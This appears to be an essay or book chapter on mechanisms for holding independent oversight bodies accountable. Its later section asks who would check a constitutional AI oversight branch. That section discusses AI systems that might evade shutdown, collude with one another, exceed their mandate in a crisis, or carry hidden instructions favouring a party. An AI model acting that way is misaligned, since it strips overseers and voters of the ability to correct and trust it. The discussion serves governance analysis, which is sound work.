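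A country can audit an independent body without using auditors who answer to the president. Yi describes an opposition bill to create a special inspector general and a governing-party bill for an audit committee of outsiders. Either could work if government and opposition had to agree on the appointments and the auditors looked only at matters such as hiring, spending and the supply of ballots. Similarly, under the Venice Commission's principles for ombudsmen, auditors may check whether an ombudsman spent money lawfully, but may not review the office's choice of problems to work on.

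### Judicial review

Courts can annul an independent body's decisions without choosing its members or directing its work. They usually have to wait for someone to sue, so they are more useful to people who can afford lawyers. Rich or powerful litigants can also use the courts to delay an investigation. President Zuma went to court to avoid setting up an inquiry that the Public Protector had recommended into the Gupta family's influence over the South African state. He lost, as Khaitan recounts, but the case took time.

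Judges can be too deferential or too intrusive. In Britain, Australia and Canada, courts may review ombudsmen's decisions, but they do so sparingly and seldom overturn them. This restraint protects an ombudsman's independence, but the low success rate of challenges doesn't show whether they fail because the decisions are good or because judges are reluctant to interfere.

South African courts intervened more forcefully after Mkhwebane became Public Protector in October 2016. The Nkandla ruling earlier that year had made the office's orders binding unless a court set them aside, so her mistakes could do more harm.

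In June 2017 Mkhwebane reported on an apartheid-era bank rescue. She ordered a parliamentary committee to begin amending the constitution to change the central bank's main task, which is to protect the value of the currency. She was an unelected official giving orders to an elected parliament on a subject no one had asked her to investigate. The High Court annulled the order within two months. In 2019 a majority of the Constitutional Court found that she had acted in bad faith and been dishonest in the litigation, and upheld an order that she personally pay 15 per cent of the central bank's legal costs.

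### Removal for cause

Courts could annul Mkhwebane's reports, but only parliament could start her removal, which required a two-thirds vote of the National Assembly. An independent panel that included a retired Constitutional Court judge found that she had a case to answer. In March 2021 the Assembly voted to begin an inquiry, and its committee eventually found her guilty of misconduct and incompetence.

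On 11 September 2023 the Assembly removed her by 318 votes to 43. The motion needed 267 votes, and the governing African National Congress, with 230 seats, could not have removed her alone. The main opposition party, the Democratic Alliance, had proposed the inquiry and also voted for her removal. The earlier judgments also helped, because members could rely on judges' findings rather than a political rival's account.

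Mkhwebane was removed two and a half years after the vote to begin the inquiry, with only about a month of her seven-year term left. The delay gave her time to defend herself, but it would have been harmful if she had kept issuing flawed orders throughout.

President Cyril Ramaphosa suspended South Africa's Public Protector, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, in June 2022, the day after she confirmed that she was investigating him over a theft of foreign currency from his game farm. A High Court found that the suspension was tainted by bias, but the Constitutional Court reversed that decision in 2023, holding that he had been entitled to suspend her. Her deputy took over the investigation, cleared Ramaphosa, and became Public Protector later that year. This does not prove that he suspended Mkhwebane to protect himself, but a president should not be able to suspend someone who is investigating him. South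 Africa could avoid the problem by giving that decision to a panel of judges.

The effect of a two-thirds rule for removing officials also depends on how parties divide the seats. The rule gave the opposition a veto in South Africa but gives it none in Hungary, where one party holds two-thirds of parliament. By contrast, Guatemala required a criminal conviction, which made it nearly impossible to remove Attorney General Consuelo Porras.

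### Peer accreditation

National human rights institutions, such as human rights commissions and some ombudsmen, are held to account in an unusual way. Their counterparts in other countries grade them against the Paris Principles, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1993. The principles require a broad mandate, independence from government and adequate resources, among other things.

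The process works in four steps:

1. An institution submits evidence about its legal position and its work to the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions.
2. A subcommittee of four member institutions, one each from Africa, the Americas, the Asia-Pacific region and Europe, reviews the application.
3. It recommends an A for full compliance or a B for partial compliance.
4. It reassesses A-status institutions every five years.

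By December 2025, the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions had given 92 institutions "A" status and 27 "B" status. "A" status lets an institution vote in the alliance and take part in meetings of the UN Human Rights Council, so losing it damages the institution's reputation and access. No government directly controls accreditation, so it is a less dangerous tool than a budget cut or a dismissal.

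Peers may still be lenient with one another, since examiners will later need good grades themselves. They can also miss a common form of capture. A timid commission is more likely to do competent work on uncontroversial subjects and avoid examining the worst abuses than to defend everything the government does. An examiner who counts reports and training sessions may be impressed by that work.

Reviewers sometimes notice when an institution falls short. In 2022, the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions downgraded Hungary's Commissioner for Fundamental Rights to B status, partly because he had not done enough for groups such as refugees and LGBT people. But he stayed in office, and the government that had chosen him suffered little.

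Membership of this network may be more valuable when a government attacks a good institution. In 2017 allies of President Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippine House of Representatives voted to cut the Commission on Human Rights' annual budget to 1,000 pesos, about $20. The commission had investigated killings in his war on drugs. The alliance protested, as did thousands of Filipinos, and the commission eventually received about $13 million. Nobody knows how much the foreign peers helped, but a domestic audit would not have given the commission allies abroad.

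### Citizen panels

Governments mostly use citizens chosen by lot to advise on policy, so there is little direct evidence about how well such citizens supervise guarantor institutions. The closest large-scale example is in Japan, where panels of 11 randomly chosen voters review prosecutors' decisions not to bring charges. Since 2009, panels have been able to force a prosecution by voting for it twice, with at least eight members in favour each time. Court-appointed lawyers then take over the case, because the prosecutors have already declined it.

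The panels address officials' failures to act, which judges often miss. They are also hard to capture, since nobody knows in advance who will serve. But few of their decisions have led to compulsory prosecutions, and most of the best-known defendants were acquitted, including three former executives of the company that ran the Fukushima nuclear plant.

The case of Ichirō Ozawa, a powerful politician, exposed a weakness in the panels: their ordinary citizens could overrule prosecutors but relied on them for the facts. A panel forced his prosecution over political funding, and a Tokyo court acquitted him in 2012. The court criticised prosecutors for giving the panel an inaccurate report of an interview with one of his former aides. A panel supervising an election commission would need its own investigators, or at least a right to hear from the commission's critics.

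### Legislative override

An override lets elected politicians reverse an independent body's decision. This addresses Waldron's objection to unelected officials having the last word, but it returns the decision to the people with the strongest reason to break the rule the body protects.

Canada's experience shows that a legislature's power to override courts should not extend to the right to vote. In 2021 a court struck down Ontario's limits on political advertising by groups such as trade unions in the year before an election. The provincial government passed the limits again using the "notwithstanding" clause, which lets legislatures override some constitutional rights but not the right to vote. In March 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled five to four that the limits violated that right, so the clause could not protect them.

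Legislators had good democratic reasons to claim a say over campaign spending, and four of the nine judges would have upheld their law. But the legislators would also be fighting the next election under that law. A country could let legislators override decisions on ordinary policy but not on electoral rules, as Canada partly does. Alternatively, it could delay any override of an electoral decision until after the next election, so that the politicians who vote for it cannot be sure of benefiting.

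### How the mechanisms fit together

The table compares the eight mechanisms by what each contributes to Bovens's three parts of accountability.

| Mechanism | Information | Debate | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | The body explains its decision | None unless others respond | Criticism, or grounds for an appeal |
| Parliamentary hearings | Witnesses and documents | Public questioning, if witnesses attend | Mostly political pressure |
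| Outside audit | Detailed evidence on money and staff | The body can answer the findings | Usually left to others |
| Judicial review | Evidence relevant to one case | Argument from both sides | The court can annul the decision |
| Removal for cause | A formal inquiry | The official can present a defence | Loss of office |
| Peer accreditation | A file of evidence every five years | Questions from foreign peers | Loss of status and access |
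| Citizen panels | Often supplied by the body under review | Discussion among members | Advice, or a binding decision if the law allows it |
| Legislative override | None required | Parliamentary debate | Parliament reverses the decision |

Audits and published reasons provide good information, but someone else must act on it. Removal and override are the easiest tools to turn into control because their consequences are severe. A sensible design therefore gives the jobs of gathering information and imposing consequences to different people. In Mkhwebane's case, judges examined her reports, a committee heard her defence, and members of rival parties voted. South Korea's auditors gathered plenty of evidence about hiring, but their lack of legal authority undermined the penalties that followed.

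### The people as a check

All these mechanisms depend on other officials or on small groups of citizens. In *We the Fourth Branch?* (2025), the constitutional scholar Yaniv Roznai proposes treating the people themselves as an institution that protects democracy. Unlike courts and commissions, which check other institutions at their own level, the people check them all from outside.

Roznai thinks citizens can resist constitutional changes in two ways. They can reject the changes in a referendum, as Kenyans did in 2005 when their president campaigned for a new constitution. They can also protest, as Israelis did in 2023 when a government with 64 of the 120 seats in parliament tried to weaken the Supreme Court. Its plan included giving the coalition control over judicial appointments and letting parliament override the court's rulings.

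Demonstrations continued for 39 weeks. In March 2023 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced that he was dismissing his defence minister, who had called for a halt to the legislation. Crowds blocked roads that night, and the main trade union federation called a general strike the next day. Netanyahu suspended the legislation, and the minister kept his job. Roznai argues that the coalition would otherwise have passed the whole plan quickly, since Israel has no second chamber and its president has no veto. He discloses that he advised the president's team on a compromise and advised an opposition party in the talks that followed, so he was not a neutral observer.

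He acknowledges that his proposal has limits. The public has no special expertise and answers to nobody, and protest movements need money, which exposes them to manipulation. Israel was also unusual because two groups gave the protests exceptional leverage. Thousands of military reservists threatened to stop volunteering, and technology companies, which account for more than half of the country's exports, let their staff join a strike.

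Crowds also cannot settle which side speaks for the people. The Israeli protesters defended an unelected court against a government that had just won an election. In South Korea, Yoon's supporters also believed they were saving democracy when they broke into a courthouse in January 2025. Protest is therefore a better way to demand scrutiny than to decide what should happen next. When South Koreans rallied over the missing ballots in 2026, parliament could investigate the election commission, so the protesters did not have to run it themselves.

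Governments can also wait for protesters to tire. In July 2023 Israel's governing coalition passed part of its judicial overhaul, a law that stopped judges from striking down ministers' decisions as unreasonable. Demonstrations against the overhaul stopped after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The Supreme Court annulled the law in January 2024 by eight votes to seven. In March 2025, with the country still at war, parliament passed another law, which gave politicians more influence over the choice of judges.

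## Who would check an AI oversight branch with power over elected governments

Israel's protesters had leverage in 2023 because the state relied on reservists and software engineers who could refuse to work. A government that could replace them with AI systems would have less to fear from a refusal. This is the main reason some people want a constitutionally independent branch that could inspect a government's use of advanced AI and perhaps stop it, but a branch with that power would itself be hard to control.

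### How AI could free a government from its own officials

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture published by the Institute for Law & AI, the American law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues that the real limits on presidents have been practical rather than constitutional. No president can follow what nearly three million federal employees are doing, and career officials can delay an order, misread it or quietly resist it. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office and "nothing will happen".

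Rozenshtein describes five ways in which AI could strengthen a president:

1. AI-enabled attacks could keep the country under constant threat, so that temporary emergency powers never lapse.
2. Automated surveillance could detect every breach of every law, including minor ones that legislators never expected anyone to prosecute.
3. The government could send each citizen a different AI-written message and drown out its critics without censoring them.
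4. Military and intelligence agencies could hide behind what the legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box", in which official secrecy surrounds a system that even its designers cannot fully explain.
5. A model trained on the president's speeches and orders could check every memo in government against the president's wishes, and supply a presidential opinion on questions the president has never considered.

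The fifth would make the other four more dangerous, because it would remove the officials who might object. Rozenshtein points out that in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, used an AI model to classify federal workers' replies to an email offering them resignation terms. The same technology could search their messages for dissent, though this example doesn't show that any government has done so.

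Populists can fairly object to officials who obstruct an elected president's lawful policies because they dislike them, but officials' resistance to unlawful orders is more valuable. South Korea's Constitutional Court found that the National Assembly was able to end martial law quickly in December 2024 partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Armed machines might have carried out the same orders in full.

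Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could authorise powerful AI systems before the executive uses them, end emergencies after 30 or 60 days unless renewed, and create an independent inspector general for AI with technical staff and access to secrets. He does not propose a new branch, and he thinks amending the US Constitution is unrealistic. He admits that the agencies under inspection might capture the inspector. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could also dismiss an inspector who exercised executive power. The best argument for a branch with its own constitutional protection is that it would be harder to dismiss.

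### How the branch could become dangerous

The branch would have to work under the same secrecy as the agencies it inspects. If it announced that a military AI system contained hidden instructions to favour the ruling party, voters could not examine the system, and the government might be unable to defend itself without revealing how its weapons work. The public would therefore struggle to tell a false accusation from a true one.

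Few people would be qualified to contradict an AI oversight branch. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which governments need experts to manage complex technology, but courts, legislators and the public then struggle to understand what the experts are doing. During the US Supreme Court's discussions of a technical pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A judge reviewing the branch's findings would also be tempted to defer to it.

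A small staff would also have a lot of discretion over what to inspect. American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact, according to Caputo. If inspectors could examine only 40 of those in a year, they could look closely at one party's favourite programmes and ignore the other's without making a false statement.

Some decisions would take effect before anyone could review them. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign AI probing the American electricity grid at 3:47 in the morning. A US military system detects the probe within 30 milliseconds and, three minutes later, has disabled foreign air defences and communications. A human officer hears about it at 3:51. An oversight branch staffed by people would be too late to stop this. If the branch let its own AI step in, an unelected machine would be deciding whether to switch off a country's defences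 during an attack.

The branch would also need access to the most capable models to test them. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It raises the possibility that, if progress became fast enough after AGI was invented, the project that built it could become a de facto world government, because its board would decide whom the system obeys. The note is about developers, but the same reasoning would apply to an overseer that could run an unrestricted copy of the best model.

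Forethought proposes reducing the danger by having several democratic governments share control under an agreement that expires after a fixed period. A national branch could adopt both ideas. Its inspectors could test models on the owner's computers without keeping copies, and any unrestricted test could require approval from two officials chosen by rival parties.

### Six powers, from inspection to removal

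How much checking the branch needs depends on its powers. Suppose a government starts using an AI system seven weeks before an election to strike ineligible people off the electoral register, and the branch hears that the system is removing mostly opposition voters.

The mildest response would be to inspect the system's code, data and records. Inspection overrules nobody, so political constitutionalists have little to object to. The complaint about who sits on the body still applies, because inspectors will learn secrets that a party, a company or a foreign state would want. A suitable check is a permanent log of every file they open, available to auditors whom both government and opposition accept.

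If the branch publishes its findings, the government may lose an election even though the branch has not ordered it to do anything. Populists would suspect the inspectors of timing the report to help their political allies. The law could set a deadline for each report and let the government publish its reply alongside. When the evidence is secret, a committee that includes opposition members could scrutinize it in private.

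A power to delay would let the branch pause the removals for, say, 14 days. Political constitutionalists would object more strongly to this power, because unelected officials would be holding up a decision by elected ones. The pause should therefore end automatically, and the branch should not be able to renew it on the same grounds, because repeated pauses would amount to a veto. Even one pause can be decisive if it comes late, since a lawful clean-up of the register could resume in time if paused seven weeks before the vote, but not if paused two weeks before.

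Referring the case to a court could have more lasting effects, because judges can forbid the programme altogether. Waldron's objection to judges is strongest when the law is vague. A court applying a ban on removing eligible voters has a definite question to decide, but one applying a duty to use AI "consistently with democracy" could end up making policy. The branch might also refer only the cases that embarrass politicians it dislikes, so opposition parties and affected voters should be able to bring such cases themselves.

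Halting a running system is riskier than delaying a new one, because people may already depend on it. Stopping the register software for three days would probably hurt nobody, but stopping a system that runs hospitals or air defences could kill people. The branch's experts would have to decide whether halting a system was more dangerous than leaving it running, and Estlund would say their expertise gives them no right to make that choice for everyone else. Legislators could list the systems the branch may never halt on its own. For all others, a halt could lapse after 72 hours unless a court confirmed it.

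The strongest power is to remove an official. If the branch could dismiss the minister responsible, or the prime minister, it would be open to every objection that critics make to Thailand's Constitutional Court. A court can't restore an elected government as easily as it can restart a computer system a week after a shutdown. The branch should at most give its evidence to the parliament or court that already has the power to remove the official.

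### How often the branch might be wrong

A fairly accurate body could still be wrong most of the times it acted. The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

If 5 per cent of 1,000 governments attempt a serious abuse of AI during one term in office, there are 50 abusers and 950 innocent governments. An oversight branch that detects 80 per cent of the abusers but wrongly accuses 10 per cent of the innocent governments would catch 40 abusers and accuse 95 innocent governments. Only about 30 per cent of its 135 interventions would be justified.

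The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Governments that attempt abuse | Attempts detected | Innocent governments accused | Interventions that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 81% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% |

Even if an AI oversight branch detected every abuse, its results would barely improve, because most of its mistakes are accusations against the many governments that have done nothing wrong. Reducing those accusations helps far more. The branch also performs worst where abuse is rarest, so a design that suits a country with a history of stolen elections could be a bad one for a country like Denmark, where abuse is rare.

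The branch can be useful even if a low share of its interventions is justified, because it may deter abuse. If fear of detection cut the proportion of abusers from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, undetected abuses would drop from ten to two, although the share of justified interventions would fall from 30 per cent to 7 per cent. The share still matters when deciding how final an intervention should be. In the original example, the interventions do more good than harm only if stopping an abuse does at least 2.4 times as much good as wrongly stopping an innocent government does harm (95 divided by 40). A two-week pause easily meets this condition if the alternative is a rigged election. Removing an elected leader probably does not, because a wrongful removal may harm democracy almost as much as the abuse would have.

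This favours a suspensive power, which delays a decision until another body confirms or rejects the objection. Suppose a court confirms 90 per cent of the justified interventions and 10 per cent of the mistaken ones. It upholds 36 justified interventions and nine or ten mistaken ones, so nearly 80 per cent of the interventions it upholds are justified. Four more abuses go ahead, but about 85 governments that did nothing wrong face only a short delay.

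The improvement depends on the judges examining the evidence for themselves. If they cannot follow it, and confirm 90 per cent of cases whether justified or not, the justified share stays at 30 per cent. Parliament is a suitable reviewer when a government openly wants to accept a risk, such as releasing a dangerous but useful model, but a poor one when the branch accuses the governing party of cheating, since that party's own members would decide.

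Delay cannot stop an abuse that is over in minutes, and a mistaken pause during a real emergency may do permanent damage.

### Rost's six tests

Judges who confirm whatever the experts tell them are a mild case of a problem that Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines in an extreme form. Rost directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI. He argues that political theory has always taken for granted that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, and he proposes six tests for any plan to give an AI system a part in government:

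1. Legitimacy: can the people it governs understand the reasons for its decisions and judge whether they are acceptable?
2. Accountability: can a forum get information from it, question it and impose consequences, as in Bovens's definition?
3. Corrigibility: can human institutions correct it or shut it down without needing greater abilities than they have?
4. Non-domination: can people effectively contest its decisions, so that they do not depend on its goodwill?
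5. Subsidiarity: does it do only what bodies closer to the people cannot?
6. Resilience: can the rest of government carry on if it fails?

Rost would reject a proposal that fails any one test, though he concedes that no existing institution passes all six perfectly. His model of a tolerable institution is the central bank, where the other checks still work when one is weak. A bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and eventually appoint somebody else.

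He then imagines a superintelligent AI with a limited constitutional role, which human institutions can override and must periodically reauthorise. He assumes that it is at least trying to do its job. Even so, he argues, three of the checks would fail together, because they all depend on people being able to evaluate the AI independently. People need to follow its reasoning to judge its legitimacy, assess its performance to hold it accountable, and recognise arbitrary decisions in order to contest them.

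An AI branch would fail the remaining tests for separate reasons. A sufficiently capable AI might evade a shutdown. Because it would outperform human institutions at almost everything, people would always have a reason to give it more work. And a country that relied on it would be in trouble if it broke. Rost thinks institutional design might solve the last two problems, but that political theorists do not yet have an account of legitimacy or non-domination that would apply to such a ruler.

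One objection is that Rost took his tests from democratic theory, so an incomprehensible ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions, which a rigged framework would not. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that authority is legitimate only if people can understand its reasons. Someone who judges governments purely by outcomes could reject that requirement. Rost's better answer to this critic is that people still need a way to measure outcomes that does not depend on the AI's own account of them.

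Existing institutions provide a little evidence. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applied the six tests to six current arrangements for governing AI, ranging from sentencing software in American courts to AI companies' voluntary commitments. Legitimacy and non-domination were under strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. However, Rost made all 36 ratings himself. The most capable models also tended to have the weakest rules, so he accepts that the sample cannot show whether capable AI or poor institutional design caused the strain.

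### A human body that uses AI tools

If people run the branch, one check on it can fail without the others failing. A parliament can question commissioners, a court can fine or jail them, and other people can follow an argument that a commissioner understands. The danger is that the commissioners will not understand their own evidence. Suppose they use an AI model to analyse 40 million voter records, and the result indicates that the government's software is biased. If the commissioners cannot explain that finding, they cannot give a judge reasons for it.

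Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people could not follow even with full access. Wisconsin's Supreme Court dealt with hidden reasoning in 2016, when it considered COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. The program's maker kept its method secret. The court let judges use the scores as advice, with written warnings about the program's limitations, but not as the deciding factor in a sentence.

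Rules for an AI oversight branch could come from administrative law, which governs how public agencies make decisions. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, observes that legislatures and courts have long supervised agencies that know more than they do. They give an agency a limited task and a clear principle to follow, and they require it to consult the public and state its real reasons rather than invent better ones later. Caputo would let AI do much of the research for decisions such as setting a risk threshold, but might leave the final decision to an accountable human.

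On this model, the branch's AI could search the voter records, and a named commissioner would have to sign and defend any accusation. The signature could become a formality, and Rozenshtein warns of "rubber-stamping" in similar arrangements. Outside auditors could test for this by mixing some false alerts in with the real ones and publishing how many the commissioners caught.

AI could also help the people who check the branch. In his 2026 article, Caputo suggests that judges and legislators could use it to search huge records and test the assumptions behind an agency's conclusions. He proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each model, recording its purpose, test results and successive versions. If an update effectively changed the rule the model applies, the agency would have to follow the procedure for changing a rule. Courts would defer to an agency's AI tools only if the agency had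 audited them properly.

This is a good answer to Rost, because oversight depends on the gap in ability between the branch and its overseers, and better tools for the overseers would narrow it. But the gap will stay wide if the branch has access to stronger models than the courts can use. And if the branch, the court and the opposition all rely on the same company's model, they may all repeat the same mistake, like the judges in the example who confirm 90 per cent of everything. The overseers need different models and their own technical advisers.

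Heavy procedure is also slow. Caputo notes that American regulators recently took three years, and had to process 700,000 comments, to change a single air pollution limit. A branch working at that pace could not protect an election seven weeks away. The fullest procedures should therefore apply to its general rules and permanent orders, and temporary orders should follow a shorter process.

### An AI that holds authority itself

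Some of these remedies disappear if the AI makes the decisions. It has no career or liberty to lose, so threatening to punish it would have little effect. People could retrain or replace it, but then whoever retrained it would control the branch.

Rost's corrigibility test raises an especially difficult problem for a guarantor institution. If the government can switch the AI off, it can do so just before it rigs an election, but if nobody can, the country has given its power away in the way Dahl feared. Requiring the government and the main opposition party to agree to a shutdown, or a court to order it, would in theory avoid both outcomes. But such a rule works only if the AI cannot get around it, and Rost says no one has yet demonstrated a design that would guarantee this for a superintelligent system.

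The most promising defence of such an AI draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that an authority can be legitimate if people do better by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. They do not have to understand its reasoning as long as they can assess its record. Rost therefore suggests limiting AI authority to areas where people can judge the results. Preventing abuses of power is a poor fit, because nobody can observe the abuse that an intervention prevented. In the example with 1,000 governments, the public would see 135 interventions but could not reliably tell which 40 were right.

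Limits on the AI's powers might not last either. Rost expects legislatures to give a successful system more tasks, each time by a proper democratic vote. In a crisis, the system might exceed its mandate and receive approval afterwards, and the boundaries between subjects are often unclear. Periodic reauthorisation is a weak safeguard once a government no longer has the staff to do the work without the system.

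Several AI systems could check one another, so that oversight would not depend on a single machine. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. It argues that these systems now exercise power of their own, not that they are persons. It calls for checks and balances among all four actors, with authority spread over many institutions. Spreading power this way makes a single failure less dangerous, but systems built by similar methods may share the same faults, and they could collude, as Hurwicz's selfish guards might. Someone also has to decide what happens when the systems disagree. If that is a human body, the country still needs commissioners who can understand the evidence, and it would be wiser to secure them before giving any AI system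 formal authority.

### AI audit rules in late 2026

Nothing like this branch existed in late 2026. The nearest American equivalents were a voluntary accord and a state law for checking AI companies.

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check the safeguards, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord created no legal duties, though *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump compared it to "a constitution" and called it "morally binding".

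In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. They did not set a date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The director of national intelligence chairs the government task force that negotiated these deadlines. The executive was therefore supervising the companies' promises, but the agreement did not specify who would supervise the executive's own use of AI.

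Illinois went further in July by making audits compulsory. From January 2028, developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor, who needs expertise in AI safety, can inspect the company and must report whether it has substantially complied with the law, but cannot delay or block a model. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted version and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

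The accord and the Illinois law apply to companies, not governments. The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as one to which a developer's own conduct contributes, and it counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage. A ministry that used AI to strike opposition voters off the register would cause none of these.

Illinois could extend its audits to its own agencies, but it would need a different enforcer. The attorney general, who enforces the law against companies, also defends state agencies in court.
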